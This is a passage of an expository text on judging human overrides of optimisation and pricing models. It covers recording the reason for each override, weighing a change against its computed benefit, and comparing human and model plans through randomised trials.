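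An override also deserves more weight when the case is unlike those the model was built for. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that a model of a salesperson's own pricing usually led to higher profits, but that human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

An analyst can learn more from overrides by recording the reason for each one before the outcome is known. If the reason is "The second program has only one room this month," the analyst can check it and add it to the formulation. "It looks more balanced" may reflect a real objective or just a habit. Changing (50, 50) to (60, 30) reduces the computed benefit from 100.5 to 90.6, so the analyst can ask whether balance is worth losing about a tenth of the total benefit. The analyst can also give the same case to a second person who hasn't seen the override. If both people make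 the same change for the same reason, a missing rule is a more likely explanation than a slip.

Outcomes are the strongest evidence, but ordinary records include results only for the plan that someone carried out. If managers override the computer mainly on difficult days, their plans will look worse than they are. Where both plans are safe, the organization can pick one at random in some disputed cases and compare the results. If the managers' plans do better only for rush orders, for example, the analyst should look for a missing rule for those orders and leave the rest of the formulation unchanged.
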